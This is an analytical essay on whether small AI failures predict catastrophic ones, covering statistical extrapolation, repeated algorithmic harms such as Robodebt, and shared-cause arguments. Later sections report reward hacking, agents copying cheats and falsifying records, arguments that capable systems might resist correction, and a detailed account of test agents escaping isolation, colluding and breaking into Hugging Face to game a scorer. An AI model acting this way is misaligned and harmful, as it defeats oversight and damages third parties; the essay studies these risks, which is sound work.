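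The medical chatbot discussed earlier has a one-in-a-million chance per consultation of causing a billion-dollar failure. After 100,000 consultations without such a failure, the upper bound on that chance is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the expected harm would be $30,000 per consultation, six times the $5,000 from ordinary errors. The firm would need three million consultations without such a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

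The bound only shows which rates the record makes implausible; it does not estimate the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to assign frequencies can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. Chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. If AI has caused no mass-death event in that time, the upper bound is 0.75 such events a year, which rules out almost none of the rates that people fear. Counting conversations instead of years makes n far larger, but there will be just as many future conversations, so the bound per year does not improve.

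The 3/n rule also requires repeated trials of the same system, so a new model interrupts the series. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning and new releases can change how an AI system makes decisions, and conclude that standard calculations of the time between failures are not enough. Resetting n to zero with every release, as the rule strictly requires, is probably excessive because successive models share much of their training and many of their safeguards, but nobody knows how much of the old record to carry over.

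### Minor injuries and major accidents

Factory safety has used a similar extrapolation since the 1930s, when the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every serious injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. The American Society of Safety Professionals still discusses this ratio. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two ideas based on it. The first is that severe accidents stand in a pyramid-like ratio to mild ones. The second is that severe and mild accidents have similar causes, so a company that prevents minor injuries will also prevent deaths.

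Data from American mines give the pyramid some support. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats. But according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former safety director at General Motors noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. The same article quotes a critic who thinks Heinrich's original data were flawed.

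Both findings can be true. A badly run mine may have more sprains and more deaths because its managers neglect the precautions against both, even if the immediate causes differ. Its injury rate would then help an inspector decide where to look, but a campaign against sprains would not save many lives.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 is the standard warning about estimating large losses from small ones. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, some of it escaped and ignited, and the blast killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP's personal injury rates had been improving. In 2007, an independent panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken those rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and cuts, which a refinery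 can reduce without fixing faulty level gauges.

A company that counts embarrassing chatbot answers could make the same mistake, because better filters might cut such answers by 90% without changing the chance of a serious cyberattack. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) add in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that a good safety record can make organisations complacent, so that staff gradually stop following the procedures that produced it.

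### Counting the barriers that remained

The nuclear industry has a better way to learn from events that did no harm. In precursor analysis, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used since 1979, analysts take each equipment failure or shutdown and identify which remaining safeguards would also have had to fail to damage the reactor core. They then estimate the probability of those failures.

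Two events that injure nobody can carry very different risks of a severe accident. If three independent safeguards remain after the first event, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a severe accident is one in a million. If only one such safeguard remains after the second, the chance is one in a hundred. Both events add zero to an injury count, but precursor analysis treats the second as 10,000 times as serious. A hundred events like the second would lead to one severe accident on average.

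The same approach would change what investigators record about AI incidents. When OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly bought something without permission, the price was less informative than whether a spending limit, a confirmation step or the bank's fraud checks would have stopped a much larger purchase.

Estimating how often those safeguards fail is harder for AI than for reactors. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI systems have no comparable parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways no analyst has anticipated. They suggest estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the assumptions. These estimates are less precise, but even a rough count of the remaining barriers is a better guide to the possible size of a loss than a count of harmless incidents.

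### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Developers can test a language model far more times than any refinery or reactor can have accidents, so language models offer a better chance to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. They aimed to predict from a small test how a model would behave when given many more prompts.

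The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, could extrapolate even from a test in which the model never misbehaved, because they estimated how likely each prompt was to produce the bad output. That probability, p, is often above zero even for prompts that the model almost always refuses. They converted it into a score, −log(−log p), because theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

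The risk can rise quickly as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 1-in-9-million chance of eliciting instructions for a poison, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1-in-3,000 chance. In natural logarithms, −log p has halved from 16 to 8, and if the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would then elicit the instructions about once in 55 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 7. A developer who tried only 1,000 prompts, once each, would almost certainly not have seen the instructions at all.

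Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time. They also had some success applying the method to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

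Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test with full responses, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas public systems handle billions of queries. They also depended on prompts in use resembling those in the test, which is least likely when attackers adapt to the model.

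*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. If one prompt in a hundred million breaks a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred. If those prompts differ in kind from the rest, ordinary prompts may give no hint of them. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts that had been flagged as toxic, it underestimated the highest chance that a response would open with an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

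One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecast. Researchers trained models so that the worst scores in a large set of tasks fell closer to the line fitted to a small set. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a simple maze with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. If the method works for larger systems, developers could partly control how well small failures predict large ones.

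Other methods avoid extrapolation by making rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a deliberately unsafe model, then reweights them to match the model under test. This method can estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long response, and a tenth of those produce a much longer one, the much longer response has a probability of 1 in 100. Further steps reach rarer behaviour. Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures apply to artificially generated prompts, not to real use.

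All of this work estimates how often a model will produce a bad output, not how much harm would follow. Instructions for making chlorine gas may lead to no injuries or to many, depending on who receives them and what they do next. To calculate expected harm, a developer would also need to estimate the loss from such outputs.

### Losses that begin at a threshold

Fitting a curve to small losses would fail altogether if harm stayed near zero until a system crossed some threshold, then jumped. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models this possibility with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a condition changes slightly. The model depends on a single fluctuating quantity, which might represent computing power, a system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. While this quantity is below the threshold, the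 system is stable and the loss is zero, but once it crosses the threshold, the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large.

The chance of an extreme loss is then the chance that the quantity goes far enough past the threshold. Perrier argues that under suitable conditions this gives losses a power-law tail, even though the system's earlier behaviour did not look alarming.

Whether losses follow a power law depends mostly on the conditions assumed. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is the square of the jump, one of the paper's options, it is proportional to that distance. Extreme losses are then only as common as extreme values of the driving quantity, so if that quantity follows a bell curve, the losses have no heavy tail. Perrier also allows for jumps that are largest just past the threshold,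 which produce a power law from almost any smooth distribution. But then a system that barely crosses the threshold would do more harm than one that goes far beyond it, which is a strange assumption about computing power or autonomy.

The paper shows that thresholds can produce heavy tails, but it has no data, so it doesn't show that AI has such thresholds. If some AI risks do work this way, a long run of small or zero losses would give no information about the size of the jump. Perrier suggests monitoring the driving quantity itself and keeping it well below the threshold, but which quantity that would be is an open question.

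## How ordinary failures become large through repetition

Some losses become large without crossing any threshold, because the same modest error happens many times. One system may make the error in millions of decisions, or many organisations may rely on the same model and all turn away the same people. Both can happen with systems no more capable than those already in use.

### One error in millions of decisions

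The total from a repeated error is simple to calculate:

total harm = number of decisions × error rate × average loss per error

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check 10 million claims a year, and 1% of the checks wrongly stop a payment. If each of these 100,000 mistakes costs the claimant $2,000, claimants lose $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years.

This kind of accumulating harm is much easier to predict than heavy-tailed losses. An auditor who checks 10,000 of the agency's decisions at random should find about 100 errors, give or take 20, which is enough to estimate the annual total to within about a fifth. Small failures can therefore be used to predict how large the harm will be, if someone takes a random sample and knows the total number of decisions. It is harder to predict how many years the error will last.

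From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported no income, and the software would calculate a debt. This was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies by hand. Once the process was automated, the number of notices reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

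In June 2021 Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this. The total claimed exceeds a billion US dollars, though the amount collected does not. The error was not hard to find. Recipients complained publicly from late 2016, and a royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against the method before the scheme began. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019.

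In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, about 26,000 of them by early estimates. Many had made small mistakes in their paperwork and had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model, in use from 2013, that scored applications for risk and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The model accounts for only some of the harm, because officials carried out the investigations and a harsh reading of the law produced the large repayments. The national ombudsman criticised one group of cases in 2017. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation has cost several billion euros.

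The third case involved a commercial prediction tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that the tool used patients' predicted future costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they received lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected automatically, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%. The study covered about 50,000 patients at one hospital, but by industry estimates hospitals and insurers applied tools of this type to some 200 million Americans a year. Nobody has a reliable total for the money or the health lost.

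Robodebt's victims received letters stating a sum that many of them knew was wrong. Patients whom the hospital tool passed over received no notice that could have prompted a complaint. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias only because they could compare the scores and medical records of thousands of patients. Their data came from 2013 to 2015, so the problem went unreported for at least four years.

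### Many organisations, one model

The number of errors may stay the same when organisations share a model, but the errors fall on different people. Suppose a million qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 651,000 | 100,000 |
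| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 100,000 |

If ten employers use independent tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If they share one tool, the chance is one in ten. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the common worry that such people would "find themselves locked out of the market". Separate audits of each employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) therefore recommends recording what happens to each person across all the organisations they deal with.

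*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail independently, and the shared tool in the example above has a ratio of a billion. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

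Employers seldom use exactly the same tool, but different language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore offer less protection against shared errors as models improve.

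The same researchers simulated 20 firms, all filling the same kind of job and each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, the figure was about 20%. If all the firms used the same model and job description, it would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the increase is error.

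Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to distinguish models agreeing for good reasons from models sharing a bias. They asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had favoured the applicant or the rival at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the models before developers trained them to be useful assistants, and 17.3% for the finished models.

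Most of that increase seems to have come from the finished models giving more weight to skills and qualifications. But the same training made the models less favourable to older applicants, by 3.6 percentage points on average. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants presented as 45 or over and 14.5% for those presented as 35 or under. An employer who tested one model could find that it chose better candidates than before, but would have no way of knowing that rivals' models were rejecting the same older people.

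*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Scores stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor session could affect nearly a year of applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, but only 522 people applied to that many, so this is about 20 people.

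Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so the data do not show how many of these rejections were mistakes. Independent assessors would often reject a weak applicant too. The researchers point out that an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, found rejections close to what independent decisions would produce. That comparison is less informative than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability.

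The study also tested how complete the exclusion was by running about 940 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. In a simulation of wider job searches, however, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

### Whether sharing a model increases the total harm

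In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan argue that the case against shared models is weaker than it seems. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates go without a job however the firms rank them. Under a shared ranking, the second-ranked candidate loses the first job but gets the next one. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but not how many people are. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

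Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation with a fixed number of jobs. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because several firms made them offers. Being able to send out many applications also gave people less of an advantage. But employers were less likely to hire the best candidates.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared screening tools must leave more people unemployed. It is less reassuring about people who stay out of work for years, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing a tool makes this more likely, because a decent algorithm would take new experience into account. The argument also depends on a fixed number of jobs, whereas the number of fraud accusations has no such limit. If ten agencies adopted Robodebt's calculation, one person receiving ten false debts would not spare anyone else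 from receiving one. A shared error there adds to the total harm, and may affect people at every agency before anyone corrects it.

### Harms that scoring one incident at a time misses

A single entry in the AI Incident Database can record a chatbot's mistake about a fare or a failure that affects hundreds of thousands of people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases, including two of the larger kind.

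One was the flood of sexualised images from Grok, the subject of the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits. Citing the research group AI Forensics, Gomez and colleagues report that users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. A full day at that rate would produce about 160,000. They think a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below their escalation threshold of 4. An assessor who scored the images one by one could therefore review all of them without escalating any.

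Grouping incidents with the same cause would help. EU rules already require financial firms to do this for computer failures, but California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining them. Even grouping may not be enough. When Gomez and colleagues applied detailed definitions of severity, the Grok case scored no higher than 3 in any category of harm, because the definitions did not cover distress or loss of dignity well. It scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine them. They escalated the case anyway, relying partly on their own judgement of the images as a whole.

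The other case has no single event to score, because it has no start date and is spread across many conversations. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement applied the 0.07% only to possible signs of psychosis or mania, and gave a separate figure of 0.15% for conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

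The figure is also not a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are mentally ill for other reasons, and a conversation can help someone as well as make them worse. It is often impossible to tell whether an individual user's illness would have developed without the chatbot. Comparing rates over time, or between versions of the model, could show whether the product was worsening mental health across the whole population.

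Gomez and colleagues propose something similar. Banks expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses rise above a set level. AI companies could likewise track signs of distress among users and report only unusual rises, since some users will always be in distress. But the companies hold nearly all the data, and so far they have published only occasional snapshots that use different definitions.

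### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In these cases, ordinary errors add up to large totals. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that such harms can combine into an existential catastrophe. Under the contrasting "decisive" hypothesis, one extremely capable system causes the disaster directly. The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is an imaginary superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and wipes out humanity because people might switch it off or could serve as raw material.

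Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has put huge numbers of people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation never recovers. Kasirzadeh attaches no probabilities to this thought experiment and calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

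One objection is that a widespread but recoverable harm differs in kind from an unrecoverable one. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity has carried on. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same distinction in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They argue that the world could eventually recover even from a disaster that affected a tenth of its population, whereas nobody can learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe. They also cite an argument that a collapse from which humanity never rebuilds is possible but extremely unlikely.

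Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected, so their collapses stayed local, and cites COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a crisis in one region can now disrupt the whole world. This is a good reason to expect shocks to spread but a weaker reason to expect them to be permanent, because economies recovered from the pandemic and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines.

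A better defense of the hypothesis is that small harms may damage the institutions that correct failures. Robodebt ended because courts, journalists and public inquiries still worked, and the government could afford to return the money. If AI harms weakened those institutions faster than they could recover, a later failure of the same kind might go uncorrected. The Australian and Dutch cases show that repair can take years, though it came in both countries.

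## Evidence that small and large failures share causes

A small failure repeated many times becomes a large failure of the same kind. A small failure can also be evidence of a larger one of a different kind, if the same cause would produce the larger harm once the system had more capability, access or autonomy. Access means the money, data and computers a system can reach, and autonomy means how much it does without a person checking.

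The Australian agent that allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class may fit this description. If it broke in because nothing in its training or instructions reliably ruled out illegal means, a more skilled agent with the same gap could break into a bank. iTutorGroup's software does not fit, because it allegedly followed a fixed rule that a more capable program would also have applied.

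The argument therefore holds only if small and large failures share a cause as well as a resemblance, and that cause persists as systems improve. Many faults disappear because developers fix them or better models stop making the mistake.

### Dung's argument

Dung first argues that some current AI systems fail because they pursue the wrong goals, not because they lack ability. In Dung's sense, a system has a goal if describing it as aiming at something helps predict what it does, so the argument does not require machines to have desires. The clearest example is a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI rewarded the program for its score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could circle, crashing into another boat and a wall, and score more than it could have by racing.

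Dung argues that lack of ability cannot explain this. Taking part in the race is easier than finding the loop, and a weaker program might have missed the loop and raced as intended. For ChatGPT, Dung points out that small changes to a question can produce much better answers, which suggests that the model already had the ability. The argument is convincing for the boat but less so for some of ChatGPT's errors. In one of Dung's examples, ChatGPT insisted that 47 was larger than 64, which could easily be a gap in ability. Dung concedes that the two explanations sometimes overlap.

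The next step in the argument is that some misalignment is the normal result of machine learning. Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they train on a substitute, such as a game score or human raters' approval, and discover by trial and error where it goes wrong. OpenAI did not foresee the loop. It used human ratings partly to stop ChatGPT giving offensive and false answers, but ChatGPT kept giving them. Developers had trained the two systems by different methods, so Dung infers that the problem is not specific to one method. Two cases are a small sample, and Dung accepts that others might show different features.

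Dung then argues that greater capability makes the problem worse. A more capable system can find more ways to raise its score without doing the task, and people have more trouble checking work that exceeds their own ability. If an AI system wrote scientific papers that reviewers could barely follow, they might not be able to tell a discovery from a plausible fabrication.

The last step in the argument is from harm to catastrophe. A system that outperformed people at planning, persuasion or hacking might resist correction, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once someone switches the system off or changes its goals. Designers could then no longer rely on trial and error. Current cases give this step little support, since the boat-racing program did not resist correction. Dung takes the step from earlier theoretical work, notably by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and explicitly declines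 to evaluate that work. Dung concludes only that aligning such systems might be very difficult if developers build them in the next few decades.

Dung says the risk might be lower because misaligned systems are less useful, which gives companies less reason to deploy them, and because a more capable system may learn more reliably from human feedback. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a point similar to the first in 2023, predicting "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems" from customers and regulators, as quoted in Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. Such pressure probably works well on faults that customers notice, but less well on a system that cheats on its developer's tests, because that system will look better than an honest one.

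### Goals, competence and data

Dung's distinction matters for prediction because failures of competence should become rarer as systems improve, while failures of goals may not. Many recorded harms fit neither description well. They occur because the system's training data reflects past discrimination or measures the wrong thing.

| Failure of | Example | If the system becomes more capable | If it gets more access or autonomy |
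|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Boat-racing program that circled for points | It may find more ways to cheat | Its cheating can harm outsiders |
| Competence | Chatbot that misstates an airline's refund rule | Errors become rarer | Each error can cost more |
| Data | Hospital tool that underrated Black patients' needs | It may reproduce the bias more accurately | The bias reaches more people |

Competence failures can still do great harm if people give an unreliable system an important job, which was CSET's concern about critical systems. But the size of that harm depends mostly on the job, so past errors in low-stakes uses predict it poorly.

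The hospital tool's developers, like the boat-racing program's, trained it on a substitute for what mattered, in this case cost. But the tool only calculated a number for each patient. It did not try different actions and repeat the ones that earned a reward, so a more capable version would have predicted costs more accurately and might have been just as unfair. That failure would not lead the tool to break into a computer. A biased classifier like this is good evidence that the same bias will affect more people as its use spreads, but very weak evidence about agents that break rules.

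Offensive output from language models is harder to classify. Dung treats it as a failure of goals, partly because a more capable model can pick up subtler stereotypes from its training text and so give worse answers. One could equally call that a failure of data. The label matters less than whether biased answers and rule-breaking rise and fall together in the same model, which experiments can test.

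Some failures are caused by a company's practices rather than by its model. If xAI is right that a faulty update outside the language model caused Grok's antisemitic posts, they suggest that xAI could change the behaviour of a widely used system without adequate checks, though they reveal little about what the model learned in training. The same carelessness could do much more damage in a system that ran something important.

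### Whether narrow misbehaviour spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of insecure code, then asked them open-ended questions. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the work, this training could make a model's answers about power, harm and social views broadly misaligned, even though it might still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Others have produced it in three model families by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

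These results suggest that, in language models at least, a narrow fault and a broad one can have a common cause. But the researchers deliberately chose bad training data, so the experiments don't show how often this happens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training may therefore bring out tendencies the model already had more than it gives the model a new goal.

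Cheating on tasks is more informative because developers do not have to plant it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, as the boat-racing program did. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to cheat during training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites it among several studies suggesting that such cheating can spread to unrelated tasks.

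Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

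Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, unless the record already contained an accepted cheat, in which case 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

A developer who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how much they would cheat as a team. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did. If an automated check accepted the cheat and the whole team saw it, nearly all the others might cheat too. But the chance of a first cheat depends heavily on how often agents cheat before seeing another agent do so. In some of Vaid's larger teams that rate was only about 1%, which would give a 15% chance of at least one cheat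 among 16 agents.

Other results suggest that the habit carries over only to a limited extent. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Without warnings, cheating rose to 30% on the first problem after three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These were released models that had finished training, so the cheating seems to have depended on what each agent could see, not on a lasting change in the model.

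Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Agents may also have copied a cheat simply because it was the only passing code they could see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Good behaviour in one set-up may not carry over to another any more reliably than bad behaviour does.

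### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it ran the models in isolated environments that it intended to keep off the public internet.

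Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the specified way.

Similar behaviour had appeared weeks earlier in more ordinary work. During training in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It tried and failed to get round the block through a shared store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. Within days other agents were leaving each other requests for files in the store. In late June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. After the store failed on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, closed the gaps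 it found and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the following week. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the package store, and other agents soon found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

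The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them. OpenAI's version made no such check, and METR believes the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and some tried to falsify their own records.

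The search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details that people had left exposed online, and the main attack began the next day. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in.

METR inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and METR does not list harming Hugging Face among their motives. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds,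 and one called the attack malicious and stayed out.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data. According to Fortune (2026), the cloud computing company Modal Labs also reported access by the agents. OpenAI says the agents got into one Modal customer's application, not Modal's own platform. Agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). The known damage was serious for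 the companies but far short of catastrophic.

### From gaming a test to attacking a company

The ordinary failure behind the break-in was reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed the training that had contributed to the incident and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. That cheat did almost no harm because it happened entirely inside OpenAI's own systems.

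By July the agents had a route to the internet, hundreds of other agents to work with and, in many cases, enough computing budget to run for days. There is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove the behaviour, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. So a known, minor failure became an attack on another company when access and autonomy increased, as the shared-cause argument predicts. This case is much better evidence for that argument than the boat-racing program, and it supports Dung's claim that capable systems find ways to cheat that their designers did not anticipate.

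The agents' own restraint did little to limit the damage. Early on 12 July, most of the leading agents stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. An analyst who counted the remaining barriers to greater harm, as nuclear engineers do, would rate this event as much more serious than an analyst who counted only its direct losses would.

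OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and its instructions for the test were to hack something. OpenAI later found, in the same kind of test, that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

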